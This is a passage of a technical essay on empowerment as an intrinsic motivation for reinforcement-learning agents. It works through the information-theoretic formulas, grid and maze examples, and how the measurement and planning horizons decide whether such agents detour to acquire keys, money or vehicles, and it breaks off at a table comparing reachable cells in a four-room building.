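# Horizon Length, Locality and Estimation Error in Empowerment-Maximizing Agents

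## What empowerment measures and how an agent pursues it

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe later. An agent is anything that senses and acts in a loop, such as a bacterium, a robot, or a program steering a figure through a maze. Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is measured in bits. It is high in a state where the agent could bring about many different outcomes and tell them apart afterwards, and zero where nothing the agent does makes a difference it can detect.

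In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function. Engineers usually write a new objective for each task, but they wanted one that needed no rewriting and that an agent could work out from its surroundings without global knowledge of the world. Their examples were high-status chimpanzees, people and states that strive for money and power, and Othello, where a player with more available moves tends to be better off. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Acquisition was therefore part of the motivation from the beginning, since money widens the range of things its owner can do. But whether an agent built on the formula acquires anything depends largely on the formula's details.

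Researchers now use empowerment and related measures mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They serve as intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes from its own observations (Belikov's 2026 tutorial, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

### The formula

At each step the agent acts, the world changes, and the agent's sensor gives a new reading. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, call this the perception-action loop. Empowerment measures the agent's control in this loop using three standard quantities.

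Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about $Y$ falls, on average, once $X$ becomes known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, given a channel $p(y\mid x)$ that turns inputs into outputs:

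$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A telephone engineer would use the last formula to ask how much a noisy line can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied it to an agent's body and surroundings. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions, the output is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the sender and the receiver are the same agent at two different times. The result is n-step empowerment:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

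Here $s$ is the agent's starting state, $n$ is the measurement horizon, and $S_n$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. If the sensor reports the complete state of the world, $S_n$ is the state at that time.

Suppose an agent can set a two-position switch and looks one step ahead. If a lamp always follows the switch, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp follows the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the agent has $1 - H(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random, the agent has no empowerment. Adding switches that all do the same thing doesn't change the agent's empowerment, because the measure depends on the outcomes the agent can reliably produce. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control.

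### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. Each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty about the outcome remains, and $H(S_n\mid A_1,\ldots,A_n)=0$. What is left to maximise is $H(S_n)$, the entropy of the outcome itself. Entropy over $k$ possible outcomes cannot exceed $\log_2 k$, and it reaches that value when all $k$ are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this: for each outcome within reach, pick one sequence that leads there, ignore the others, and choose evenly among those picked. Writing $R_n(s)$ for the set of distinguishable states that the agent can reach in $n$ steps,

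$$E_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

Salge and colleagues derive this result, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give a short proof of it.

The simplest case is an endless open grid on which the agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, with a sensor that reports its position. One cell lies at distance zero, four at distance one, eight at distance two, and in general $4k$ at distance $k$. Adding these up gives $2n^2+2n+1$ cells within $n$ steps. (The "stay" action matters more than it seems to. Without it the agent would have to land on cells of one colour, as on a chessboard, and a 5-step horizon would cover 36 cells instead of 61.)

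| Steps | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 221 | 7.79 |
| 20 | about 10^14 | 841 | 9.72 |

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the number of reachable cells, which adds about 2 bits of empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that this logarithmic growth is typical of uniform surroundings. Empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something unusual, such as an object the agent can move.

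On the open grid every cell has the same empowerment, so an agent maximizing it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Walls make empowerment vary from cell to cell. The 2005 paper also included a 10 by 10 maze, in which an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. Over 5 steps, empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). It is low in dead ends and high where several corridors meet. Because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, a fourfold increase in that number always adds 2 bits, whether from 11 to 44 or from 1,100 to 4,400.

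### From a map of values to behaviour

Agents usually maximize empowerment greedily. In the procedure described in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), the agent computes the empowerment of every state it could reach with one action, then takes the action that leads to the highest value. In the maze, the agent compares its current cell with the open neighbours, moves to the best one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. The number of moves the agent plans ahead is set separately from $n$, and a greedy agent plans one move ahead however large $n$ is.

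The distribution over action sequences that achieves the maximum in the formula is hypothetical, and it differs from the distribution that describes what the agent does. It may include many sequences that end badly. In a world with a pit, falling in counts as one more reachable outcome, so it contributes to the empowerment of the cell beside the pit. An agent following the map would still avoid the pit, because once it is at the bottom with no way out, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed handling being eaten by a predator in the same way.

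Empowerment therefore depends on the state, the rules of the world and the available actions, not on the agent's habits. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider et al., 2025) concludes that an agent can raise its empowerment only by going to more empowered states. A state is the whole configuration of the world, not just the agent's location, so picking up a tool or pushing a crate aside also takes the agent to a different state. Pursuing empowerment can thus involve resource acquisition, which means obtaining and keeping something that expands what the agent can do later, despite some disadvantage in the meantime.

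Greedy choice is not the only option. Ji and colleagues study an agent that treats empowerment as a reward at every step and maximises the total, with each further step of delay shrinking the reward by a factor $\gamma$, the discount factor:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Such an agent can put up with a poor stretch now for a better position afterwards, which a greedy one cannot.

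### Noise, and why exact computation stays short

When actions have uncertain effects, counting outcomes no longer works, because the possible outcomes of two action sequences may overlap. The standard tool in this case is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the probabilities of action sequences that achieve the channel capacity.

The algorithm begins by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then averages over the sequences to find how likely each outcome is overall, and measures how far the results of each sequence $a$ depart from that average:

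$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid s,a')}$$

Next it multiplies the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats from the averaging step. This tends to raise the probability of sequences with distinctive results and lower that of sequences whose results other sequences also produce. The average of $d(a)$, weighted by the current probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. The starting probabilities can be anything as long as none is zero, because a probability of zero would stay zero when multiplied.

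Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, restate the guarantee that the procedure's estimate climbs steadily towards the true capacity, and that getting within an error $a$ of it takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/a$. But each round can take a lot of computation. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, puts the total work at the number of inputs times the number of outputs, multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly. For an empowered agent the inputs are action sequences, and $|A|$ actions over $n$ steps give $|A|^n$ of them. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over 5 steps and about $10^{14}$ over 20 steps.

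Pinto and Ribeiro's work gives some idea of the practical limit on computing capacity. They set out to compute the capacity of a communication line that drops bits at random. Using graphics processors and code written around the structure of that channel, they handled inputs of up to 31 bits, or about two billion possible inputs. An agent with five actions has more than a billion possible action sequences over 13 steps. It also has to repeat the calculation for every state it compares because, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) makes explicit, the calculation for one state reuses no results from neighbouring states.

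If the world is deterministic and the sensor reports the full state, a program doesn't have to list the action sequences. It can keep the set of states reached so far and expand it one step at a time. On the open grid, that set has only 841 members after 20 steps. With noise, this isn't enough, because the algorithm needs the spread of outcomes for each sequence.

Researchers who compute empowerment exactly choose short horizons. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) compares another kind of agent with an empowered one in an arena of several rooms, where an agent in the open can take nine actions. The empowered agent had a horizon of 5 steps, long enough to consider entering the next room but short enough to keep the computation manageable. Nine actions over 5 steps make 59,049 sequences. For larger problems, researchers replace the exact value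 with a learned estimate, usually one whose expected value is at most the true mutual information.

### Fixed sequences and responsive skills

All of these calculations assume open-loop control, in which the agent commits to its whole action sequence in advance. In closed-loop control, later actions may depend on what the agent observes along the way.

If the world is deterministic and the agent knows its rules and the starting state, observing before each action doesn't increase empowerment, because the agent could have predicted every reading. In a noisy world, empowerment can depend entirely on these observations. Suppose a gust of wind randomly turns a small robot to face north or south, the robot then rolls one cell forward or back, and the final reading shows only its position. If the robot chooses open-loop, without checking its heading, both "forward" and "back" take it north half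 the time and south half the time. Its choice carries no information about its final position, so its empowerment is zero. If it can check its heading before choosing, it can reach either cell at will, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues hypothesized in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. They cited Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which extends the formalism to feedback and works out an example in which feedback does increase empowerment. The example of the robot in the wind suggests caution about the hypothesis whenever chance events occur between the first action and the last.

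Closed-loop versions have become common because they suit machine learning. In place of a list of actions, the agent selects a code $z$, and the code picks out a skill: a policy that the agent follows for many steps, reacting to what it observes. Ji and colleagues define empowerment over such skills. They also replace the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time, at which the agent stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so that $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a measurement horizon of about 20 steps. If $S_+$ is the state at the stopping time, then

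$$E_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I^{\pi}(Z; S_+\mid s_0), \qquad E_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+\mid s_0)$$

where $\pi$ now stands for the whole set of skills. The left-hand quantity is potential empowerment, the most control that the agent could exert from $s_0$ with the best possible skills. The right-hand one is effective empowerment, the information that one particular set of skills does carry into the future from there, when the agent picks among them evenly. The original n-step measure is of the potential kind. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues described it as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

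Effective empowerment can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it. In the best cell of the maze, potential empowerment over 5 steps is 5.52 bits. If an agent in that cell has four skills, each of which takes it to a different cell, and chooses among them with equal probability, its effective empowerment is 2 bits, while the cell's potential empowerment is still 5.52 bits.

Agents that maximise these two quantities also behave differently. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks states of high potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, with every route down still open. One that maximises effective empowerment learns to go down by many distinguishable routes. Most large-scale methods maximise effective empowerment. They train skills to be distinguishable from one another when started at a given point, but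 do not search for a better starting point. A finding that such a method fails to accumulate anything is therefore weak evidence about an agent that seeks high potential empowerment, and vice versa.

### What the sensor reports

The formula counts only outcomes the agent can distinguish, and the agent's sensor determines which those are. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) specifies this explicitly with a matrix that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Two agents with the same body in the same world can have quite different empowerment maps if one has a sensor the other lacks.

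Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv showed how large the effect is by placing a single box on the open grid. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position, and computed 5-step empowerment for each combination.

A fixed box blocks some paths, so empowerment drops slightly near it, from 5.93 bits (61 reachable cells) to as little as 5.86 (58 cells). Reporting the box's position makes no difference because it never changes.

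A box that the agent can push but not perceive has no effect on empowerment, which stays at 5.93 bits across the map, as on an empty grid. Once the sensor reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent can reach no more cells than before, but it can now distinguish walks that end in the same cell and leave the box in different places, which gives about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. By coincidence, the empty grid also has 221 cells within 10 steps, so a nearby box can increase this agent's empowerment as much as doubling its horizon would.

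A resource can thus raise empowerment in two ways. The sensor may report its position or quantity, as with the box. Or the resource may go unreported but change what the agent can do to the things the sensor does report, as fuel extends the range of a robot that senses only its location. The fixed box also acts in this second way, but it lowers empowerment by blocking the agent's movement, even when the agent cannot perceive it. The pushable box that the agent cannot perceive does not raise empowerment in either way, so an agent maximising empowerment would have no interest in it.

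The horizon limits both routes. 5-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere more than 5 cells from the pushable box, so a greedy agent that starts 20 cells away has no difference in empowerment to guide it toward the box. An agent with fuel for a hundred moves also has the same 5-step empowerment as one with fuel for a thousand. Yet the money and status that inspired the measure bring benefits over years, and people gather them long before they have any particular use for them. Does maximizing empowerment over a few steps still drive an agent to gather resources over long distances and times, even though in most worlds it can only estimate its empowerment?

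## The horizon of the measure and the horizon of the agent

An agent that maximizes empowerment has two horizons. Its measurement horizon is the number of steps, $n$, over which it computes each state's empowerment, and its planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead when choosing which states to head for. The greedy agent 20 cells from the pushable box had a measurement horizon of 5 steps and a planning horizon of 1. A longer planning horizon would have let it use the high empowerment values already on its map next to the box, whereas a longer measurement horizon would have changed the values themselves.

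The literature often blurs the two horizons. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) presented an early method for estimating empowerment with neural networks. They call the length of the measured action sequence the "planning horizon" and add that the agent is curious only about places within that distance. This is true of a greedy agent, but their own agent chooses its actions with a planning algorithm such as Q-learning, which learns the value of an action from the immediate reward plus the value of whatever comes next. Such an algorithm passes values back from state to state, so a place that affects the measure only from 5 steps away can attract the agent from 50. The measure can't do this by itself because it is computed separately for each state.

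Discount factors cause the same confusion, because a discount can apply to either the measure or the agent's policy. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* applies one within the measure, summing empowerment over many horizons and giving the longer ones less weight. This changes the empowerment values assigned to states but not how the agent plans. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets two discounts, one for the measure and one for the policy that seeks empowered states. Both were 0.99 in the simulated robot tasks, which makes each horizon about 100 steps, and 0.95 in a survival game, which makes each about 20. Because the two discounts were always equal, the results can't show which of them the behaviour depended on.

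*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects, in its appendix on empowerment, that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. The planner can supply the discount rate, but the first objection stands because nothing in the definition determines the value of $n$. The appendix also points out that in some worlds an agent can choose an early outcome and a late one independently, while in others choosing one determines the other. A measure that uses only the final state can miss this difference, and neither a longer $n$ nor a better planner is sure to fix that.

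### Three agents with the same map

Suppose three agents have the same body and sensor, and each has the exact value of $E_n$ for every state. They differ only in how they use these values to choose actions.

The greedy agent moves to the best neighbouring state or stays put. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes the continuous version, which follows the local slope of empowerment. In this version, the time horizon is a parameter of the empowerment measure.

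The searching agent considers every plan of $D$ moves. It adds up $E_n$ over the $D$ states that each plan passes through, makes the first move of the best plan, and searches again from wherever it ends up.

The discounting agent maximizes $\sum_t \gamma^t E_n(s_t)$ over an unlimited future, but rewards beyond its effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count for increasingly little.

Each agent now starts at the mouth of a corridor with $d$ cells. In every cell of the corridor, empowerment is 0.3 bits lower than at the mouth. At the far end is a place where empowerment is 0.5 bits higher than at the mouth for as long as the agent stays there. The agent can either cross the corridor or stay at the mouth forever.

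The greedy agent never enters the corridor, however long or short it is, because the first cell is worse than the agent's current cell.

For the searching agent, the trip costs $0.3d$ and earns $0.5(D-d)$ in the moves that remain. It pays when $d$ is less than $0.625D$.

The discounting agent compares a loss over the first $d$ steps with a gain on every step after that:

$$-0.3\,(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{d-1}) \;+\; 0.5\,(\gamma^{d}+\gamma^{d+1}+\cdots) \;>\; 0$$

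Multiplying through by $1-\gamma$ gives $-0.3(1-\gamma^d)+0.5\gamma^d>0$, or

$$\gamma^d > \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 0.375$$

| Agent | Planning horizon (steps) | Longest corridor it enters (cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Searching, $D=10$ | 10 | 6 |
| Searching, $D=20$ | 20 | 12 |
| Searching, $D=100$ | 100 | 62 |
| Discounting, $\gamma=0.9$ | about 10 | 9 |
| Discounting, $\gamma=0.95$ | about 20 | 19 |
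| Discounting, $\gamma=0.99$ | about 100 | 97 |

The measurement horizon $n$ appears in none of these conditions and affects the outcome only through the map, which sets the 0.3 and the 0.5. (In a real corridor, a longer $n$ would also raise the values of the last few cells, because the far end is within reach from them.) An agent with a 5-step measure and a discount factor of 0.99 will therefore accept 97 steps of reduced empowerment to reach something that is outside the range of its measure until it is nearly there.

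That the discounting agent's limit comes out so close to its effective horizon is an accident of the numbers. With a cost of $c$ bits per step and a gain of $g$ bits, the limit is

$$d < \frac{\ln(1+g/c)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \approx \frac{\ln(1+g/c)}{1-\gamma}$$

Because of the logarithm, the size of the prize matters much less than the discount factor. If the prize at the far end were 5 bits instead of 0.5, the agent would go only about three times as far, whereas raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 would make it go ten times as far.

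Real corridors can also be much worse than this one. On the grid from the previous section, a passage one cell wide leaves only 11 cells within 5 steps, so a greedy or planning agent that enters from open ground gives up about 2.47 bits of empowerment. If a pushable box waits in the open at the other end, the gain is at most 1.86 bits. The longest corridor worth crossing for a planning agent then falls to 5, 10 and 55 cells for discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

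A discounting agent will also go further for a durable asset than for a consumable one that gives it the same control until it runs out. Suppose the extra 0.5 bits in the first corridor came from a can of fuel and disappeared after 10 steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the longest worthwhile corridor would shrink from 19 cells to 9.

The limit disappears when the agent gives up no empowerment on the way to the box. On the open grid, 5-step empowerment is the same everywhere away from the box, so a discounting agent with exact values will walk to it from any distance for any $\gamma$ above zero. But the incentive becomes very small with distance. From 200 cells away with $\gamma = 0.95$, going to the box adds only about 0.001 bits to the discounted total of about 119 bits for staying put, so a tiny error in the agent's values could stop it from setting off.

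So the planning horizon limits an agent only where the agent has to get worse off before it gets better off. Where one option is at least as good as the other at every step from the beginning, neither horizon need matter. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct such a case in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent either inspects the machine or plays with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display off for good. Playing keeps the display responding to the machine's buttons. Empowerment is 1 bit at each step when the live display is due to respond and zero at all other times, so playing gives at least as much empowerment as inspecting at every later step, and often more. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent with empowerment as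 its reward always plays, for every $n$ and every discount factor between 0 and 1.

### What it takes to acquire something

Acquiring a resource has the same shape as the corridor, with a cost now and a benefit later. An agent that computes $E_n$ exactly will go out of its way for a resource only if two conditions hold:

1. There is some state the agent can reach where having the resource makes a difference within $n$ steps, and the sensor reports that difference.
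2. That state lies within the planning horizon, near enough for the later gain to outweigh the loss on the way.

A key that opens one door is a good test because it is useless almost everywhere. Take an agent with a 5-step measure whose sensor reports only its own position. The key is 12 steps away, and the agent would have to carry it another 15 before the space behind the door came within 5 steps. The agent's empowerment doesn't change when it picks up the key, or for most of the walk to the door. The first condition still holds, even though the whole errand is more than five times as long as the measure, because an agent standing near the door with the key can reach more cells than one standing there without it.

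What remains is the planning horizon. The greedy agent has no reason to pick up the key, and one that searches 20 moves ahead never gets as far as the benefit. If the errand costs 0.3 bits per step and the door is worth 0.5, as in the corridor, 27 steps is too far for a discount factor of 0.95 and well within range for 0.99. If the errand crosses open ground and costs nothing, the discounting agent fetches the key in either case. (It does have to know what the key is for. A planner can pass back only the values of states that its model contains or its experience has covered.)

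Money is a harder case because it is useful in many places and often takes a long time to use. It easily meets the first condition at a shop counter. If each purchase takes one step and costs one coin, and the sensor reports the goods, money multiplies the number of outcomes within reach. But the agent can make at most 5 purchases in 5 steps, so at the counter it has the same 5-step empowerment with 5 coins as with 1,000, and it gains nothing from a sixth coin, whatever its discount factor. It doesn't have to spend any of the coins, since empowerment counts what the agent could do.

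This changes if the agent has living costs. At one coin per step, 1,000 coins keep its options open for much longer than 5 do, so a discounting agent has a reason to save. The planning horizon then limits how much it saves. At a discount factor of 0.95, a coin that the agent won't need for 100 steps has a weight of about 0.6%.

Now suppose that the agent can order any of 16 goods, which arrive 20 steps later, and that its sensor detects goods but not orders. A 5-step measure doesn't count this choice when the agent places the order, because delivery is more than 5 steps away, or when the goods arrive, because the agent has already chosen. Since the measure doesn't count the choice in any state, a longer planning horizon doesn't help, and the agent places no value on money for the options it provides.

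The agent can still value money for what a particular purchase does. If one of the goods is a vehicle that lets the agent make two moves per step, it can reach 221 cells in five steps instead of 61, which permanently adds 1.86 bits. If earning the price costs 0.3 bits per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will work for up to 5 steps to buy the vehicle, one with 0.95 for up to 22, and one with 0.99 for up to 179. These agents want money only for the vehicle, not for the other 15 things it could buy, which is a much narrower motive than people usually mean when they say that money is power.

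Belikov proposes a world where every action uses energy, and where the agent's movements become noisy or some actions stop working once its reserve falls below a critical level. He expects an empowerment maximizer to avoid low reserves and return to charging points, but he has not yet tested this experimentally. Under the conditions above, his expectation is sound for an agent that plans far enough ahead. However, a greedy agent with a 5-step measure has the same empowerment on a full battery as it does 6 moves above the critical level. If the nearest charging point is 30 steps away when its empowerment first drops, the agent responds far too late to get there before its reserve falls below that level.

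### Control tasks solved with short lookahead

Some of the best-known empowerment results come from agents with very short horizons of both kinds. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested an agent on three simulated balancing problems without rewarding it for balancing. At every time step, the agent greedily took the action that led to the most empowered state, so its planning horizon was one action.

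The first problem was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With five torque settings and 3-step empowerment, the calculation for each state covered 125 action sequences and looked 0.6 seconds ahead. The agent swung the pole upright and kept it there for the rest of the 20-second run. Its path was almost the same as that of a controller optimized for this goal.

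The second was a bicycle. The agent again used 3-step empowerment, but it held each action for 4 simulation steps, which extended the horizon without adding more sequences. It kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and recovery was physically impossible from many of the starts where it failed.

For the acrobot, a two-link figure that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips, Jung and colleagues needed 5-step empowerment, with each action again held for 4 simulation steps. The agent swung up into a handstand and stayed there. One of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller, but this works only near a handstand, so the agent still had to get there and select it.

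Empowerment didn't rise at every step of the acrobot's swing, even though the agent is greedy, because a swinging body can't stop where it is. If every available action leads to lower empowerment, the agent takes the least bad one, and the motion may carry it through the dip. The agent at the mouth of the corridor can stand still, so its motion never carries it through a dip in this way.

In a second experiment with the pole, the agent had to learn the dynamics as it went, and it did so quickly despite being greedy. It added a bonus to actions whose results were uncertain under its model, and settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. A standard learning method with an explicit goal took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states, though it eventually did the task somewhat better.

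Jung and colleagues described empowerment as "fundamentally local" and credited their success to the smoothness of the three systems. In a smooth system, empowerment values rise towards the best states even from far away, so an agent that compares only its next few states still heads in the right direction. For each task, the team searched informally for the shortest horizon that worked, so the results show only that some short horizon was enough for each problem.

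None of the three problems contained a gateway, Jung and colleagues' term for a particular place that opens up new ways of acting. They expected empowerment to detect a gateway only when it was within $n$ steps. Keys, tools and shops are gateways, so success at balancing is weak evidence about whether a greedy agent would acquire them.

They did map a world with gateways, but they didn't run an agent in it. In this world, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four stops and drops them off at another. The 3-step empowerment is higher at the stop where the passenger is waiting and in cells up to 2 steps away. Once the passenger is in the taxi, empowerment is higher around the destination instead.

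The passenger thus acts as a key, with the destination as its door. The rules also suggest that a greedy taxi would drive up to a passenger from nearby and then wait, because picking the passenger up uses an option it currently has, and it can't drop the passenger off until it reaches the destination. If the destination is more than a few cells away, empowerment falls when the passenger gets in. The drive is then a corridor, and empowerment rises more at its far end than it did at the pick-up point, so only a taxi that plans beyond its next move has a reason to make the trip.

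### Adding up one-step empowerment

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, built an agent that planned further ahead while keeping the measure as short as possible. They trained a network to estimate a lower bound on one-step empowerment, written $\hat E_1$, and then trained a policy to collect as much of it as it could over $T$ steps:

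$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat E_1(s_t)\Big]$$

This is the searching agent's sum, but a trained policy replaces the fresh search at every move. Karl and colleagues noted that $T$ is used only to train the policy, so changing it doesn't require estimating empowerment again, and that the agent could accept a short-term loss for a later reward, which the corridor requires.

A one-step measure was enough to produce sensible behaviour in four simulations. A pendulum swung up and balanced. A ball in a box stayed towards the middle, since it lost any part of its movement directed into a wall. Four balls with laser range-finders kept away from the walls. They also moved closer to one another without colliding, because their readings change more when another ball is nearby. A two-legged robot learned to keep its balance, because moving its legs has little effect once it has fallen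 over.

With a single ball, a wall changes one-step empowerment only if the ball could touch it with its next move. Yet walls influenced the trained policy from up to $T$ steps away, and the policy treated all positions alike only in the central region from which the ball could not reach a wall within the summed horizon $T$. Part of the reason is probably that training kept the policy somewhat random, so a ball near a wall risked drifting into it.

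Karl and colleagues then repeated two of the experiments with a longer measure. For the ball, they compared a policy trained on 10-step empowerment with one trained on accumulated one-step empowerment, and the two spent their time in very similar parts of the box. For the pendulum, the maps of 5-step empowerment and accumulated one-step empowerment both peaked where the pole stood upright and had a steadily rising path to the peak.

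These comparisons show that a short-horizon measure summed over more steps can replace a longer-horizon measure in a smooth world with one obvious best region, but not that the two are interchangeable. Neither world contained anything to acquire, and Karl and colleagues did not vary how far away a better state was or how hard it was to reach. What matters in both worlds can also be measured one step at a time, because a wall or a fall reduces the effect of the next action.

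Belikov gives an example where the sum fails. An agent makes two binary choices and observes nothing in between. It then observes a 1 if the choices differed and a 0 if they matched. Judging from the observations alone, neither choice has any one-step effect. The first changes nothing the agent can observe, and if the first was random and left no trace, the second is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1. The one-step values therefore add up to zero over any planning horizon, even though two-step empowerment is 1 bit because the two choices together determine the result.

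The example works only because the state does not record the first choice. If it did, the second choice alone would determine the result, and one-step empowerment would be 1 bit at that point. A key in the agent's hand is such a record. It preserves the effect of an earlier action until the agent reaches a place where that effect changes short-horizon empowerment, and a planner that looks far enough ahead can then work back from the door to the key.

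## How the most empowered states change as the measure looks further

A planner can work back only from differences that appear on its empowerment map, and the measurement horizon determines which differences appear. Besides adding detail, a longer horizon can move the peak to a different kind of state, and past a certain length it can make empowerment equal in every state.

### Short horizons and global position

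One-step empowerment depends only on what is directly next to the agent. In the 10 by 10 maze, it ranges from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can stay put or move one way, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no adjacent walls. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field.

With more steps, the measure covers more of the maze. Depending on where it starts, an agent can reach 3 to 13 of the 100 cells in 2 steps, and about 23 to 85 in 10 steps. Klyubin and colleagues plotted each cell's 10-step empowerment against its average distance to all the others and found the two "roughly anti-correlated", meaning that cells closer on average to the rest of the maze tended to have higher empowerment.

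This is a little surprising, because average distance depends on the whole maze and 10-step empowerment only on the part within 10 steps. Counting explains the connection. If $d(s,v)$ is the number of steps from cell $s$ to cell $v$, and $N$ is the number of cells, then

$$\sum_v d(s,v) \;=\; \sum_{k\ge 0}\big(N-|R_k(s)|\big) \;=\; \sum_{k\ge 0}\big(N-2^{E_k(s)}\big)$$

A cell 3 steps away is out of reach at 0, 1 and 2 steps, so it adds 3, its distance, to the sum on the right. The total distance therefore combines empowerment at every horizon, with one term for each. At 10 steps, 15 cells are still out of reach from the best cell in the maze, and about 77 from the worst. The 10-step term predicts the total well if the cells that are more empowered at 10 steps also tend to be more empowered at 3 and 20.

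Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the connection on two much larger worlds. They treated each state of a world as a node in a graph and each action as a link to another node. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure of a node's importance that equals 1 divided by the node's average distance to all the others.

Anthony and colleagues began with the open grid and the pushable box, using a sensor that reports the positions of the agent and the box. Following every sequence of 30 actions from the centre produced a graph of 419,121 states. With the box in its starting position, they compared the centrality of each agent position with its 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment. Wherever the box was within reach, both rose as the agent came closer to it. They called this correlation very strong but showed it only in plots, without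 coefficients.

Some of the agreement may come from the way Anthony and colleagues built the graph. The grid is infinite, so they cut it off at an equal number of steps from the centre in every direction. A finite patch of empty grid also has its highest closeness centrality in the middle, although empowerment on an infinite empty grid is the same everywhere. They got consistent results with graphs of 20, 25 and 30 steps, but all three had the same centre, so this check can't rule out the problem.

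Their other world was a scale-free graph, in which a few nodes have many links and most have few, as in social networks and the web. They built one with 400,000 nodes by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. Among the more central nodes, even 2-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness centrality, and 3-step empowerment correlated more strongly.

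The connection between empowerment and centrality fails in the box world when the box is beyond the horizon, because empowerment is then constant while centrality still changes with distance from the box. Salge and colleagues suggest that the connection may require a world whose structure is similar throughout, because an agent's surroundings give no information about a distant region with different rules. They left open exactly which worlds qualify.

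The connection can fail even in a world whose rules are the same everywhere. One example is a building with four square rooms, each 21 cells wide. Each room has a corridor, 10 cells long and one cell wide, that runs from the middle of one wall to a central crossing. The average distance to the other cells is about 26 steps from the crossing and about 38 from the middle of a room. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and its sensor reports its position.

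| Horizon (steps) | Cells within reach of the crossing | Cells within reach of a room's middle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 (4.39 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) |
| 10 | 41 (5.36 bits) | 221 (7.79 bits) |
| 20 | 441 (8.78 bits) | 451 (8.82 bits) |
| 30 | 1,281 (10.32 bits) | 479 (8.90 bits) |
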